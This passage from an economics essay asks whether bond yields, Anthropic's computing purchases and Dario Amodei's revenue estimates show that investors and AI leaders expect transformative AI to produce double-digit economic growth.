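| 50 percent | 4.7 percent |
| 100 percent | 8.3 percent |

A 20 percent chance of a boom raises the yield only slightly. The bond's payment, like the winnings from Moll's bet, is worth less to people after a boom, so buyers care mainly about the outcome without one. Long-term yields can therefore show that investors aren't confident of a boom, but they are much less useful for distinguishing a small chance from none.

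### What bond markets show

*Transformative AI, existential risk, and asset pricing* (Chow, Halperin and Mazlish, 2023) applies this reasoning to AI that raises world growth above 30 percent a year. It points out that real rates should also rise if investors expect AI to destroy humanity, because nobody would have a reason to save. High real rates could therefore mean that investors expect either growth or disaster, while low rates are evidence that they expect neither.

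Chow and colleagues also tested whether expected growth raises real rates. Most earlier research estimated real rates by subtracting a guess about future inflation from ordinary bond yields. Their study used inflation-linked bonds from the United States, Britain, Canada and Australia, whose yields are already real rates. Higher yields on these bonds tended to precede faster growth over the next 10 to 20 years. That correlation is weak evidence by itself, since the bonds have existed for only a few decades and the observations overlap. But Chow and colleagues found similar results when they examined changes in growth forecasts, news about valuable patents, and inflation forecasts for 89 countries.

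In an earlier post, Chow, Halperin and Mazlish noted that real interest rates at horizons of 30 to 50 years were low. They concluded that either transformative AI was unlikely in that period or markets were badly underestimating it.

Real yields have risen a lot since the early 2020s, but 30-year inflation-linked Treasury bonds still yielded only about 2.5 percent at the end of 2025, which is below the lowest figure in the table. This is strong evidence that bond investors weren't confident of sustained 10 percent growth. But it is weak evidence about whether they saw a 20 percent chance of such growth, because a small change in impatience or η would move the yield by more than the 0.6 points that separate a 20 percent chance from none.

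Yields on two- to ten-year Treasuries rose again between the Federal Reserve's July and September 2026 meetings, by about 0.35 percentage points. Higher real rates accounted for most of the increase at longer maturities. According to the Federal Reserve, market commentators gave several reasons, including geopolitical tension and heavy corporate borrowing to build AI infrastructure. So AI may already be raising interest rates, but through this borrowing rather than because households expect to be richer.

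### Can we read growth expectations from yields?

Long-term bond yields have fallen on AI news, although the Ramsey rule implies they should rise. Andrews and Farboodi (2026), in *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?*, studied US bond yields around 30 major model releases between November 2022 and December 2025. Long-term yields on both ordinary and inflation-linked bonds fell around the releases and stayed lower for weeks. The declines came mainly with releases that forecasters interpreted as good news about AI progress.

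One explanation is that investors became less optimistic about growth. But Andrews and Farboodi think the results may instead show that investors take transformative AI seriously. The Two Cents' *U.S. Treasury Investors' Massive Bet on AI* suggests that good news could lower yields because Treasury bondholders benefit from productivity growth. For example, faster growth brings in more tax revenue, so the government can repay its debt more easily and lenders may accept a lower return.

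Fear of unemployment could have the same effect. If AI made the owners of a few companies very rich, average consumption would grow quickly, but workers who expected to lose their jobs would save more. The simple version of the Ramsey rule assumes that everyone shares in the growth, while Amodei expects growth with mass unemployment.

The kind of growth matters too. Marginal Revolution's *Will transformative AI raise interest rates?* (2025) objects that economic growth is "not really one thing". If growth only gives people more of what they already buy, an extra dollar becomes less valuable to them. But if AI is about to produce treatments that add decades of healthy life, a dollar might be worth more once those treatments arrive, so people would save for them.

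Other effects would strengthen the original argument. Maresca (2025), in *Strategic Wealth Accumulation Under Transformative AI Expectations*, models a world where a household's wealth determines how much AI labor it will control. Before the technology arrives, households therefore compete to accumulate wealth, and interest rates rise substantially.

Share prices are no easier to interpret. Faster growth raises companies' future profits, but higher interest rates make those profits worth less today. Chow and colleagues show that either effect can be larger.

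Given these objections, bond yields are a poor guide to the probability of a boom. But nearly all of the objections depend on effects that would have to offset a very large rise in rates. If investors were sure that growth would average 10 percent for decades, real yields near 2.5 percent would be surprising.

### Why doesn't Anthropic buy more computing power?

A company's spending can also be evidence that it expects a boom. In February 2026, Patel told Amodei that if a "country of geniuses" is one to three years away, its work should be worth trillions of dollars a year, and asked why Anthropic was then spending less on computing than some of its competitors.

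Amodei answered that he is less certain when the revenue will arrive than when the technology will. A company has to reserve data centers a year or two before it uses them. If Anthropic assumed its revenue would keep growing tenfold a year, it would order $1 trillion of computing a year from the end of 2027, or about $5 trillion over five years. If revenue then reached only $800 billion, or the technology arrived a year late, he said, the company could not avoid bankruptcy. He therefore plans for hundreds of billions of dollars of computing and accepts that Anthropic may not be able to serve all its customers.

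Patel replied that the geniuses wouldn't need to wait for slow customers, because they could start their own companies or develop better AI. Amodei questioned whether $1 trillion a year of computing would bring substantially more than $300 billion. He also said that manufacturers couldn't produce enough by mid-2027 to fill the $10 trillion order Patel seemed to have in mind.

A simple example supports Amodei's caution. In the illustration he gave Patel, $100 billion of computing, half of it used to train new models, supports $150 billion of revenue. Suppose a company can order either $300 billion or $1 trillion of computing for a given year, but the boom is late and customers spend only $300 billion.

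| Order | Profit if the boom is on time | Profit if the boom is late |
|---|---|---|
| $300 billion | $150 billion | 0 |
| $1 trillion | $500 billion | −$700 billion |

The larger order has a higher average profit only if the chance of an on-time boom is above two-thirds. Amodei's hunch was that a country of geniuses had roughly even odds of arriving within one to three years, and he thought the revenue could take longer. Since a $700 billion loss would also destroy the company, the smaller order is sensible even for someone who expects AI to transform the economy soon.

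But as Patel pointed out, the same behavior would make sense for someone who thought trillions of dollars in revenue were ten years away. Anthropic's purchases are consistent with Amodei's forecasts but only weak evidence for them.

Patel also asked about Anthropic telling investors that it planned to be profitable from 2028. A company on the verge of such a boom might be expected to reinvest everything. Amodei replied that profit in this industry mostly depends on errors in predicting demand. If a company orders too little computing capacity, it makes money because customers use most of it, but its researchers have less to work with. Ordering too much leaves plenty for the researchers, but the company loses money.

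### Is the industry investing enough for double-digit growth?

Amodei also replied that the industry as a whole is already building at the pace Patel had in mind. His rough estimates imply annual costs of $100–225 billion for the capacity under construction in 2026 and $3–4.5 trillion for the 300 gigawatts he thought possible in 2029.

Companies would have to order that capacity in 2027 and 2028, before they knew whether the revenue would come. Unless revenue had already grown enough to make the orders safe, some company would have to take the kind of risk that Amodei says could ruin Anthropic. Those orders will be better evidence of what the companies believe than their purchases so far.

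Anthropic's extreme scenario requires about $66 trillion of extra capital in the United States alone by the start of 2030. Five years of payments for 300 gigawatts of AI data centers worldwide would come to $15–22.5 trillion at Amodei's prices, including running costs. That would provide at most a third of the capital required, so firms would have to invest in much more than computing.

Borrowing costs also constrain the largest data center companies. According to the Federal Reserve's minutes, they were paying noticeably more than the government to borrow because they were issuing so much long-term debt. A company that expects growth and interest rates to rise should borrow long-term at a fixed rate, but this is also an ordinary way to pay for buildings.

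### Three trillion dollars from sixty trillion of wages

Amodei gives a different estimate of AI revenue in a footnote to *The Adolescence of Technology*. He puts the value of all human labor at $60 trillion a year. A company that supplied labor at 20 percent of the human cost and had a 25 percent market share would earn

$60 trillion × 0.20 × 0.25 = $3 trillion

a year, even if lower prices didn't lead anyone to use more labor. He was showing how large AI fortunes could become, not estimating economic growth.

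Still, $3 trillion looks small compared with the growth he expects, since 10 percent growth would add more than $10 trillion to world output in the first year.

The growth implied by the footnote depends on what "market share" means. If AI does a quarter of all work, it replaces labor worth $15 trillion and costs $3 trillion, so customers save $12 trillion, about a tenth of world output. If the displaced workers found equally productive jobs, the gain would add roughly one percentage point a year to growth over ten years, or two points a year over five years. This is far below sustained double-digit growth, though more investment would increase the gain.

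The other possibility is that AI does all work and this company has a quarter of the market. The industry would then earn $12 trillion a year. Growth models most easily produce growth above 10 percent under such full automation. Revenue of $3 trillion for one company fits either case, so we can't infer from the footnote whether to expect growth of 3 percent or 30 percent.

### Do the leaders have a reason to exaggerate?

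AI companies benefit when investors expect rapid growth. They pay for data centers before they know how much customers will buy, so they depend on shareholders and lenders who expect that demand. Amodei told Patel that a company with no revenue couldn't raise money or buy more computing power for the following year. Musk's forecast of a tenfold larger economy relies on humanoid robots, which Tesla hopes to sell.

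Amodei's warnings of mass unemployment could also promote his company, even though they frighten the public and invite regulation. An AI system that can replace a worker is worth up to that worker's wage to an employer, so the more jobs AI can do, the larger its market. Amodei's footnote starts from the world's wages for this reason, and so did Patel when he argued that Anthropic should buy more computing. To an investor, a forecast that AI will replace a fifth of workers also implies enormous sales. US unemployment was 4.1 percent in August 2026, slightly lower than in late 2025, so national figures don't yet show such job losses.

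Some of Amodei's other statements are harder to explain as salesmanship. He has suggested a tax on AI revenue and has said publicly that he wouldn't bet his company on its own growth trend. Microsoft also has much to gain from enthusiasm about AI, yet Nadella treats 10 percent growth as a benchmark that AI hasn't met. Financial interest alone therefore doesn't explain why Amodei and Musk predict such growth.
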